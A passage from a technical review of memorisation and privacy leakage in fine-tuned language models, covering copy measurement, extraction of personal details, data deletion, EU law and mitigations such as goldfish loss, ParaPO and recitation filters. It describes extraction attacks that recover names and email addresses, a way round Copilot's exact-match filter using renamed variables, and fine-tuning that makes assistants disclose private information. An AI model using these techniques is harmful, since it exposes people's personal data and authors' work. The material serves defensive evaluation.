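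No single minimum match length is enough to measure copying. A 50-character minimum gives an overlap rate that the developer can compare with the 2024 figures, but it counts many common phrases. A 50-token minimum removes nearly all chance matches. When Barmina and colleagues searched the training data for pieces of their own prompts, which the models had not seen, the longest match was 49 tokens. A 1,000-character minimum picks out the most serious cases. All three miss copies with changed details, which the embedding comparisons described earlier can help find.

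Rare copying requires a large test. If a share *p* of answers contains a long match, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of finding a match that occurs in a proportion *p* of answers, a test needs about 3/*p* answers. A match that occurs in 100 answers per million therefore takes about 30,000 answers to find, and one that occurs in 1.2 per million takes 2.5 million. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In Barmina and colleagues' test with everyday sentences, at least one of ten continuations contained a long match for 3.3–7.2% of prompts, several times the rate for single continuations. But answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so ten of them provide less information than ten answers to different prompts.

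For the human baseline, the developer should ask people to answer a sample of both sets of prompts without looking anything up or using an AI system. Text collected online is less suitable because it may already contain plagiarism. People's answers should be about as long as the assistant's, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a match.

Developers can run such a test as a routine part of releasing a model. *Mimir* (2026) reports a test of a small model that used 1,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 openings of training documents, and searched all 141 million training documents for matches. With the document openings as prompts, 847 of the 141 million documents, or six per million, shared a run of at least 50 tokens with an output. That rate is low partly because the outputs from 2,000 prompts can match only a small fraction of the documents. The share of answers that contain a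 match would be more useful to a user.

The results should include the mean and median overlap for each group of prompts and the share of answers above each threshold. They should also show the longest matches beside their sources and note whether the answer credited the author. The mean alone can be misleading. In the 2024 study, human film reviews and Gemini's answers both averaged about 7% overlap, but half of the reviews had none and about 3% were almost entirely copied.

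## Keeping personal information out of answers

Tests for long copied passages do not show whether an assistant discloses personal information. Such disclosures can start with an ordinary web page.

### How personal details become part of an answer

People put personal details on public pages when they sign forum posts, describe symptoms in the hope of a diagnosis, or ask for advice about a named relative or landlord. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large image dataset scraped from the web, examined 168 résumés and cover letters whose subjects also had an online presence. Most gave contact details such as a telephone number or home address, and many included a photograph, a date of birth or even a passport or driving licence number. Some disclosed information about other people. Twenty of the documents appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting one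 copy would not have removed them from the web.

Ines Calder, the invented baker, gives her name, blog, city and former job in her post. Suppose she had added that her neighbour Joan, at number 12, can no longer eat bread because of coeliac disease. Joan did not write the post and may not know it exists.

Using the post as a training answer makes this sentence riskier, because training then directly rewards the model for mentioning Joan's illness. For this reason, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) put invented personal details into the assistant's replies in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. The question about stale bread gives no clue to the illness, so the model has to memorise it, as with Calder's years in Leeds.

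Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested the effect of such unpredictable details. Their models read invented job applications and had to supply each applicant's "portal number". When a simple rule connected the number to other details in the application, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, they memorised each applicant's number.

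An assistant can also take personal information out of its original setting. Forum readers can see who wrote a post and when, but the assistant may repeat personal details from that post years later to someone who only asked about bread.

### Strings, facts and settings

An assistant can leak exact text, such as a person's telephone number, or a fact, such as that the person has coeliac disease. Software can search the assistant's answers for the number. The fact can be worded in many ways, so testers have to ask the assistant about the person and recognise the fact in its answers.

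An assistant can also use information outside the setting where someone shared it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the relevant standard "contextual integrity". Whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who is sharing it, with whom and why. A doctor may properly share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. If an assistant reads about a hospital appointment in a user's calendar and mentions it in an email to the user's manager, it breaches this standard without having memorised anything in training.

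### Recovering details from a fine-tuned model

Furukawa and Oprea built training conversations from medical and legal questions on Reddit, using the replies people had posted as the first answers. A Llama model then wrote further turns, in which the user asked for help with a task such as emailing a doctor, and the reply included an invented name, email address or date of birth. The strings the researchers tried to recover were therefore in the answers Llama generated, not in the Reddit text.

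They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on these conversations and searched for the model's most probable completions of sentences such as "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is". The table shows how often the right value was among the top 50 completions for the medical data.

| Detail sought | What the attacker knows | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Name | 7.9% | 15.9% |
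| City | Name | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| City | Redacted training record | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Date of birth | Redacted training record | 0% | 2.6% |

The figures before fine-tuning measure how often the model can simply guess correctly, which is sometimes possible because many email addresses contain the owner's name. The attack needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, which many chat users never see. It still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's developer interface, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and recovery of email addresses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. A developer who trains on full documents but publishes redacted copies would make the attack easier, because the copies supply the text around each missing detail.

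Experiments on hospital records found much more leakage. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes models fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The models learned to produce a list of diagnoses, rather than a passage of existing prose, from a patient's history and laboratory results. When prompted with text from these records, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B produced 3,192 identifiers that matched the originals: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This count covers only the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from it how many the original model would have produced from the same prompts.

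Much of what leaked must have come from the patients' histories, which were part of the input. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested for such leakage directly in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, then gave them the 50 tokens that came before a patient's or doctor's name. Llama 3.2 1B supplied the right name once before fine-tuning and once after. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, it was right 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but those completions covered only 15 distinct names each time.

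Keeping personal details out of the answers therefore seems worthwhile, but the Yale results show that details in the instruction are not necessarily safe.

### How one person's data affects another's

The risk to one person also depends on whose data the developer adds or removes. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each address only once. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages and counted how many of the addresses appeared in its output. They trained the model to continue plain text rather than to answer questions with existing writing.

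The researchers trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later model on 10% more than the one before. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Part of the increase came from addresses that had been in the data all along. Adding other people's addresses raised the number revealed from the first 10% by a factor of up to about 7.5.

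Similar names help to explain this. The researchers found 177 addresses that the model did not output just after training on them, but did output later, once it had trained on other text with overlapping pieces. When they removed the later text that shared a name with these addresses and repeated that part of the training, all but 10 stopped appearing. By the same mechanism, a new batch of forum posts by other people called Calder could make Ines Calder's address easier to extract.

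Removing data can also expose people. The team deleted every address the model had revealed, fine-tuned again from the original model and repeated the same prompts, and new addresses appeared. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. The newly exposed addresses had been among the easier ones for the first model to predict, so they were probably close to appearing from the start. Retraining alone also changes which addresses appear, but the models retrained after deletions revealed more distinct addresses than five control models retrained on the full data.

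These results cover one kind of string, mostly in an old and fairly small model, and nobody seems to have repeated them with found answers. They still give a developer who honours a deletion request good reason to test afterwards whether the model reveals other people's details.

### Harmless training that makes an assistant less discreet

Fine-tuning can also change how an assistant handles information it receives during use. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this with PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an assistant has read private material and must decide whether to share it. In one, a bank manager asks for help with his son's school project on savings, and the assistant finds a customer's balance in the manager's notes.

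The researchers generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two answers. In one, the assistant used whatever information seemed relevant, and in the other it asked before consulting additional sources. Neither set of answers contained an obvious breach of privacy. The table shows the percentage of PrivacyLens scenarios that four of the six models handled correctly.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After proactive answers | After cautious answers |
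|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

Goel and colleagues describe the loss after cautious training as negligible, but three of these models lost between 10 and 16 percentage points. Some of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, although training on the proactive answers did far more damage than cautious training.

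Another of their datasets, TweetSumm, clearly did use existing human writing as answers, since it contains real replies from customer support staff on Twitter. Training on 3,000 examples lowered PrivacyLens accuracy by 17.1% for GPT-4o mini and 18.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, relative to the original scores. Training on school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by only 1.7%. Training on emotional conversations lowered it by 24.3% and 20.4% but hardly changed the models' scores on a safety test and a common-sense test, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have missed the problem.

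The researchers did not compare the support replies with newly written or generated answers to the same customers, so these results do not show that found text is worse than other text. The results do suggest which documents need attention. The examples that weakened a model's privacy protection most were mostly personal accounts met with sympathy, which are common on forums. Brisk, practical exchanges did less harm. Removing the worst 10% of the emotional conversations reduced the drop for GPT-4o mini from 24.3% to 14.9%. Mixing in cautious examples also helped, but even an equal mix of cautious and proactive examples lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 65%.

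### Removing details before training

A developer first runs a detector over the whole document, before cutting it into answers, and replaces the identifiers it finds. Furukawa and Oprea measured how well Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source detector, found identifiers in their medical conversations.

| Detail | Share masked | Share of masks that covered personal information |
|---|---|---|
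| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Telephone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| People's names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

The detector missed 38% of locations, so 10,000 posts with one location each would still contain about 3,800 of them. It also masked medicine doses as dates. The test used invented details in standard formats. An email address that a forum user writes as "ines at calder dot com" to avoid spam would probably be harder to detect.

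Labels that replace personal details in training text can end up in the assistant's answers. Furukawa and Oprea's model, trained on masked text, often wrote a label such as "PERSON" where the user needed a real name. Only 64.3% of its replies to medical requests involving personal details were free of such labels, compared with 100% for the model trained on unmasked text. For most found answers, it would be better to cut the sentence containing the personal detail or rewrite it without the detail. Where the answer needs a name or number, the developer can invent one, taking telephone numbers from the ranges reserved for fiction.

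Even a perfect detector would leave some people recognisable. Without her name and link, Calder's post still describes someone who ran a Leeds bakery for eleven years and froze the unsold bread at four o'clock, so former customers might recognise her. Li, Qian and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with patients' records and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detector had missed, along with 98 other potentially sensitive details. Many were minor. Of the 30 identifiers, 23 were the patient's sex, and 32 of the other details recorded only who had supplied the medical history. But another 19 of those details concerned matters such as drug or alcohol use, which standard lists of identifiers do not cover.

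Résumés, private correspondence, support tickets and posts about another person's health contain so much personal information that little useful text would remain after redaction. Email and chat logs were also the most heavily memorised types of text in tests by Borkar and colleagues. A developer can drop all these types of document except where the assistant needs them. For the remaining documents, a person should read a random sample after redaction, because the detector's output doesn't show what it missed.

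### Testing with invented people

To find out whether the model would memorise details that slip through, the developer can plant some, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did with their customer codes:

1. Write several hundred posts by invented people, each with a random detail such as a four-digit code, and make training answers from them in the same way as from real posts.
2. Put half of them in the training data, some once and some several times, and hold back the rest.
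3. After training, ask questions that name the person but do not contain the code, and record how highly the model ranks the true code among all 10,000 possibilities.
4. Compare the ranks for planted posts with those for the posts held back.

If the true code ranks *r*-th among *N* possibilities, its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

A code ranked first out of 10,000 has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1. The developer can use the score to detect memorisation long before the model prints a code in an ordinary answer. The developer should also ask the model the questions that the posts answer, such as how to store bread, because users are more likely to ask those.

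Stopping training early reduces memorisation, but the test is still needed. Developers usually stop when the model no longer improves on unseen examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this removes much of the memorisation but helps least with rare details in otherwise predictable text. Most personal information in forum posts is of this kind. In the hospital study, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

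After any deletion, the developer should retrain the model, repeat the original prompts and add new ones about people who remain in the data, especially those with names like the deleted person's.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect the trained model. During training, software caps the size of each document's gradient and adds random noise to the total before updating the parameters. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ in one document. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

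$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the main limit. Suppose an attacker has one guess at a random four-digit code that appears in a single document. Without the document, the guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, including the document can raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in 10,000. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in 10,000. Actual leakage may be much lower than these limits.

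The guarantee weakens when several documents contain the same detail. For *k* documents, ε becomes *k*ε and δ also grows. If the code appears in three posts, the limit at ε = 2 rises from 0.075% to about 4%, and at ε = 8 there is no useful limit. To protect a person instead of a document, the developer has to group all the documents about that person and cap their combined effect. This is difficult with web text, because several neighbours might post about Joan's illness, some without giving her surname.

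Szep and colleagues tested differential privacy with ε between 2 and 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On the discharge summaries, it reduced the output of names from anywhere in the dataset by more than 60%, the largest reduction among the methods they compared. But training was unstable, results varied widely between runs, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text. Preference training that favoured masked passages over the originals was more reliable, and protected names better when the researchers sampled many answers. It offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, though, and the developer must already know where some of the personal details are.

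Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning on student essays and clinical cases. Their alternative, TRAP, splits the data in half and trains a reference model on one half. While the main model trains on the other half, TRAP penalises it for giving any token a much higher probability than the reference model does. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of quality. However, the main model learns from only half the data in each run, and the method assumes that each person's details appear in only one half. If both halves mention the same person's illness, both models can learn it and the penalty may never apply.

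### What European data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even when it is already public. A developer who collects Calder's post therefore needs a legal basis for using it. Companies usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to have a real need for the data and to weigh that need against the interests of the people concerned. Health information has stricter rules. These have an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it would not apply to Joan's illness, because Calder posted about it.

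The GDPR also applies to the finished model unless the model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case and can consider evidence such as how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted extraction attempts.

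A low score on everyday questions would therefore not be enough to show that a model is anonymous. In Furukawa and Oprea's model, fine-tuning roughly doubled the chance of finding someone's email address in 50 guesses, and a developer whose model behaved the same way would struggle to call it anonymous.

People can ask a developer to erase or correct their data, and the developer normally has a month to respond. Deleting Calder's post from the training data is easy with good source records, but removing its effect on the model is harder. An output filter can block her name, but the model may still have memorised the details. Retraining is expensive and may expose someone else. According to the Board's opinion, regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

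Correction is also difficult because a model can produce false statements that appear in no document, which leaves no source page to correct. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had said a Norwegian man murdered two of his children, and had mixed the invented crime with true details such as his home town.

Regulators have not barred the use of public posts for training. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission allowed Meta to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, after the company agreed to clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details. Two days later a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an emergency order to stop the training. The Irish regulator also opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of public posts on X to train the assistant Grok, and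 another in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated. The Meta decisions concern people who had an account and could object through it, whereas Joan has no account on Calder's forum and nobody would have notified her.

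## Reducing verbatim copying before, during and after training

Redaction and differential privacy protect facts about people, but most of an author's prose contains no personal details. To stop an assistant copying that prose verbatim, a developer can change the training answers, the training process or the way the finished assistant produces text. Some of these measures reduce copying from the answers used in fine-tuning, and others reduce copying from text the model memorised in pretraining.

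### Removing duplicates

Duplicates easily get into a set of found answers. Forum members quote each other, other sites copy popular posts, and a method that takes several excerpts from one page may use the same sentence twice. Each extra copy makes the model more likely to memorize the wording. Deduplication software looks for long runs of text that occur in more than one answer and keeps only one copy of each.

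The best-known result is from pretraining, where Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication software. The effect may be smaller or larger for answers taken from existing human writing, depending on how many duplicates they contain.

Software that looks for exact repeats misses copies with small changes, and these also contribute to memorisation. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers put ten versions of a passage into a model's training data and measured how reliably an attacker could tell that the model had trained on it, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, ten versions with four tokens changed scored 0.87, and ten with about a third of the tokens changed scored 0.68. A single copy scored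 0.59. Four or eight changes were enough for software that removes repeated runs of text to miss the copies. Detecting that a model has seen a passage is easier than getting the model to recite it, so these scores do not measure how much near copies would increase recitation.

Cleaning the fine-tuning set does not remove copies of the same posts from the pretraining data. Neither does removing the documents that a classifier predicts the model will memorise.

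### Rewriting the answers

If another model rewrites a found answer, the assistant no longer trains on the author's exact sentences. This should reduce copying, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the pretraining data of a set of models, some of which received paraphrases instead. The models trained on paraphrases did not recover the original test questions, but they still revealed personal facts. In the distillation experiment described earlier, training on a teacher's continuations also led to less memorisation than training on the original documents, but those continuations were often new text rather than paraphrases.

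How much rewriting helps must depend on how much of the text it changes. Nguyen and colleagues told their rewriting model to copy text where possible, which would leave many of an author's phrases in the training answers. Training on several lightly edited versions of a page could be worse than using the page once, because the planted-passage experiment suggests that near copies add to memorization. A developer can compare each rewritten answer with its source and have the model redo any that share a long run of words with it.

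Copyright generally doesn't protect facts, but as Wei and colleagues note, it does protect expressive elements of a work beyond its literal text. Anyone can explain in their own words that bread goes stale fastest just above freezing. But a paraphrase of a short story that keeps its scenes, characters and jokes in the same order may carry over protected expression, even though a search for matching text might find nothing. Rewriting is therefore safer for practical advice than for fiction.

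### Fewer passes and earlier stopping

The simplest change during training is to make fewer passes through the data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept most of their experiments to well under five passes, because with longer training their strongest models memorised the endings of all the documents. But a model may need several passes to learn its task, so a developer has to decide when further training is no longer worth the copying it causes.

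Slack and Al Moubayed stopped training when their warning sign, the share of four- to six-token runs that the model gets right, averaged more than 20% across the fine-tuning data. Across six models of 2.8 to 70 billion parameters, this lowered the average share of memorised examples from 18.4% to 8.3%. Task performance was 7.8% below the best that ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

The order of the data might also matter. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget passages that appear only early in pretraining, and recommend putting sensitive text there. This advice may not apply to fine-tuning, because in the earlier experiment with customer codes, the model remembered early codes better than late ones when the learning rate fell during training. Wei and colleagues also found that models memorise a passage less well when it makes up a smaller share of a larger pretraining collection, but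 a developer with only a few thousand answers has little other text to mix them with.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish loss gives the model a whole answer as input but trains it to predict only some of the tokens. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, usually excluded one token in four from the loss. When the model later starts to reproduce the answer, it has to guess the excluded tokens, and a wrong guess makes its output diverge from the original text.

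For an instruction *x* and an answer *y*₁ to *y*_T, let *G*_t be 0 for a token that the developer leaves out and 1 for every other token. The loss is

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t G_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss without the omitted terms, averaged over the tokens that remain. Take ten words from Ines Calder's invented post about bread, and treat each word as one token:

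| | Wet | the | crust | under | the | tap | give | it | ten | minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that after ordinary training the model gives every word a probability of 0.99, so it reproduces all ten words about 90% of the time. With goldfish loss, it might still give the eight trained words 0.99, but give only 0.5 to "tap" and 0.2 to "ten", the two words left out of training. The chance of an exact copy then falls to about 9%. But the model might write "Wet the crust under the faucet, give it five minutes", which is still close to Calder's sentence and gets the time wrong.

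Training must leave out the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore choose which tokens to leave out by hashing the tokens just before each one, for example the last 13. A hash is a calculation whose result looks random but is always the same for the same input. If two web pages contain the same paragraph under different headings, training will leave out almost the same tokens from both copies. If someone has edited one copy, training may leave out different tokens from each, and the model can learn from one version what it missed in the other.

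In a deliberately severe test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with ordinary training and none with goldfish loss. The main drawback is extra computation, because with one token in four left out, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion. Leaving out fewer tokens may be enough for long texts. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving out 2% of tokens kept an 8-billion-parameter model from reproducing long book passages that it had been trained on 128 times, without lowering its benchmark scores.

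Leaving out tokens during training protects short answers much less than long ones. Hans and colleagues give an example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each trained token and 0.95 to each omitted one. Leaving out a third of the tokens lowers the chance of reproducing a 256-token passage from 77% to 1%, but lowers the chance for a 16-token passage only from 98% to 75%. A two-sentence excerpt from a forum is much closer in length to the 16-token passage.

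The method also works less well on text that the model has already memorised. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 405 billion parameters, with half the tokens left out of the loss. Goldfish loss reduced memorisation to about the level for articles outside the training set, but memorisation rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that model had memorised the missing tokens in pretraining. This weakness matters here because found text is quite likely to have been in the pretraining data.

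Slack and Al Moubayed compared goldfish loss with early stopping on the same fine-tuning data. With goldfish loss, the models memorised an average of 6.05% of examples and lost 5.18% in performance, both lower than with early stopping. Their own penalty did slightly better, at 5.45% and 4.95%. It raises the loss when the model becomes much more confident about a short run of tokens than it was before fine-tuning, which requires running the original model alongside the new one. They say their version of goldfish loss chooses the omitted tokens by random sampling. If the choice changed from one pass to the next, the comparison understates how well the hashed version works.

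### Training the model to prefer a paraphrase

The measures so far act on the new answers. *ParaPO* describes a form of preference training aimed at older text. The researchers gave a model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. Another model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase *r* to the memorised passage *m*, using the loss

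$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(r)}{p_0(r)} - \beta \log \frac{p(m)}{p_0(m)}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns during this training, and *p*₀ is the probability it assigned before. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls when training makes the paraphrase more likely relative to the memorised passage.

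The table compares a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an assistant built from it, Tülu 3 8B. The web and book columns give the share of passages that the model continued closely when given the opening. The creative writing column gives the share of 11-word runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also appear in a large text collection. The last column gives the share of requested public-domain texts whose opening words the model recalled reasonably well.

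| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 with ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tülu 3 with ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Tülu 3 with switch, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Tülu 3 with switch, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

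The passages in the web and book tests were not used in the training, so the model had learned to avoid memorised wording in general. It had also almost lost the ability to quote. To restore that ability, the researchers trained a version with either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in the system prompt, and mixed in ordinary preference data. This version quoted as well as before when copying was on. It copied less when copying was off, but its AlpacaEval 2 score in that setting fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

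The switch also shows that the memorised text is still in the model, so later fine-tuning might bring it out again. Short matches hardly changed in the creative writing tests. The researchers suggest that the model starts reproducing a memorised passage and departs from it only after a long run. They tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters, and the method does not address copied plots or characters.

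Preference training worked less well with random web passages than with memorised ones, lowering Llama's score on books only to 12.6%. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases, without training the model to prefer them to the originals, lowered the score to 11.8% and slightly increased copying in creative writing. Methods that made the model "unlearn" a set of books brought its score on those books to nearly zero but barely affected copying in creative writing. A developer could also apply preference training to found answers that the finished model recites, though the researchers did not try this.

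Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, found a larger effect with a simpler method. They had Pythia base models generate text with no prompt, then fine-tuned the models on that text. Exact extraction of other memorised text fell by more than 95%, while benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. Text from a differently trained family of models was much less useful for improving a model, so developers can't assume that any synthetic text will work. A fall in exact extraction also doesn't mean that the model has lost the memorised text, as the earlier tests on Llama 3.1 405B showed.

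Other proposals include *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which works while the model generates text.

### Asking for original wording

After training, the simplest measure is to instruct the assistant not to reproduce existing text. Aerni and colleagues added such an instruction to the standing instructions of several assistants and repeated part of their test. Average overlap fell from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Anthropic's ordinary instructions for Claude, which did not ask for originality, also reduced overlap slightly, but had no effect on matches longer than about 100 characters.

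Even with the specific instruction, long copies still appeared occasionally, some of them 600–700 characters. In the *ParaPO* tests, a similar instruction reduced Tülu 3's overlap in creative writing only from 8.7% to 8.4%, but cut its recall of quotations from 28.0% to 17.3%. The two studies used different prompts, tasks and measures, so it isn't clear why one instruction worked so much better. An instruction makes a model less likely to copy, but the model can't check its output against its training text.

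### Blocking exact matches

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another.

To make this fast, they used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a match where none exists but never misses a run it has stored. Theirs took up only 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte collection because it left out rarely repeated runs. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, but without the rare ones the filter would not have protected a post that appeared only once. A developer who wants to protect only the documents behind the fine-tuning answers could store every run from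 them in a small filter. Protecting text from pretraining is harder, because someone who fine-tunes another company's model usually doesn't have its pretraining data.

The filter guarantees that no stored run appears, but a model can satisfy it with very small changes. Suppose the limit is ten words, and the model begins to recite Calder's sentence about staling. The filter blocks the tenth word, "going", and later the twentieth, "freezing". The model might then write:

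> Staling isn't the loaf drying out, it's the starch turning back to crystals, and that happens fastest just above zero.

Eighteen of the 20 words are hers and in her order, but no ten consecutive words match. Ippolito and colleagues saw models produce near-copies like this on their own, with misspellings, changed capitals and extra spaces. They also tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which at the time blocked matches of about 150 characters. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, but when they gave it the opening with French variable names, it wrote the rest, also with French names.

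Measurements that count only exact matches also miss near copies. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included close copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that many attempts that fail to extract a passage exactly still produce a nearly identical copy. A developer who adds an exact-match filter and then tests the assistant with an exact-match search will find no copying, however many near copies remain.

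A filter can also block text that the assistant ought to produce. A ten-word limit would prevent the assistant from quoting Calder's sentence, even with her name and a link, or giving a user the Gettysburg Address. It would also interfere with common phrases and standard licence notices. A 150-character limit allows short quotations, but also uncredited copying of the same length. Because the filter checks only the wording, a developer has to add exceptions to permit quotation, for instance for text that the user supplied or that the assistant is quoting from a named source. Looser matching would catch more near copies, but might block answers that merely resemble an existing text.

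### Recitation filters in commercial assistants

Google's Gemini has a filter that stops an answer when it detects recited text. In the book experiments reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply marked "RECITATION", with the title of the book and the position of the match, for books including *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *Sapiens*. The filter acts on older text and still worked after the researchers had fine-tuned the model.

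Even with the filter on, the fine-tuned Gemini produced 41.6% of *Sapiens* in runs of more than 50 words over many attempts. The researchers attribute some of Gemini's lower scores on other books to the filter, but they could not turn it off to measure its effect.

Aerni and colleagues found that OpenAI's models sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. A filter can block the whole answer or cut off the rest of it, even if only one passage was copied. Aerni and colleagues also warn that outsiders can use such filters to learn about the data behind them. For example, if a filter stops a particular sentence, that suggests the sentence is on the provider's list of text to block.

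### Testing several measures together

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared several of these measures on the same data in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They fine-tuned two models on 5,000 invented patient records and 100 planted ones, each containing a made-up drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They repeated the planted records between one and 64 times, then measured the probability each model gave the correct drug name and how well it predicted unseen records.

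Goldfish loss preserved most of the benefit of fine-tuning but gave the drug names little protection, probably because a name is only a few tokens long. Differential privacy protected them much better but reduced capability more. Ordinary rewriting fell between these two methods. Telling the rewriting model to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible invented one gave the best balance between protection and capability. Training on five different rewrites of each record was no better than training five times on one rewrite.

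This test measured leakage of short facts, so its ranking may not hold for copied prose, where goldfish loss has done well. The top-ranked method can also change details, which is a drawback for found answers. In one published example, it replaced the patient's made-up drug with imatinib, a real cancer medicine. Invented details are acceptable in records used only as training examples, but they would be errors in an answer that users rely on.

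Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could score the rewritten records without a training run. Its privacy scores correlated closely with measured leakage (0.89), but its quality scores correlated negatively with the trained models' capability (−0.64), so developers still need a trial run to find out whether rewriting has harmed the assistant.

No published test seems to have compared all these measures on found answers and counted near copies as well as exact ones. Until one does, it makes sense to start by removing duplicates and rewriting the answers, because both change the data before the model trains on it. Goldfish loss is most useful where the author's wording has to stay and the passages are long. None of these removes what the model memorised in pretraining, so a developer concerned about older books also needs preference training or a filter.

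| Measure | Copying it reaches | Best measured effect | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | New answers; older text only if done before pretraining | About a tenfold fall in memorisation, in pretraining | Computing time | Misses edited copies |
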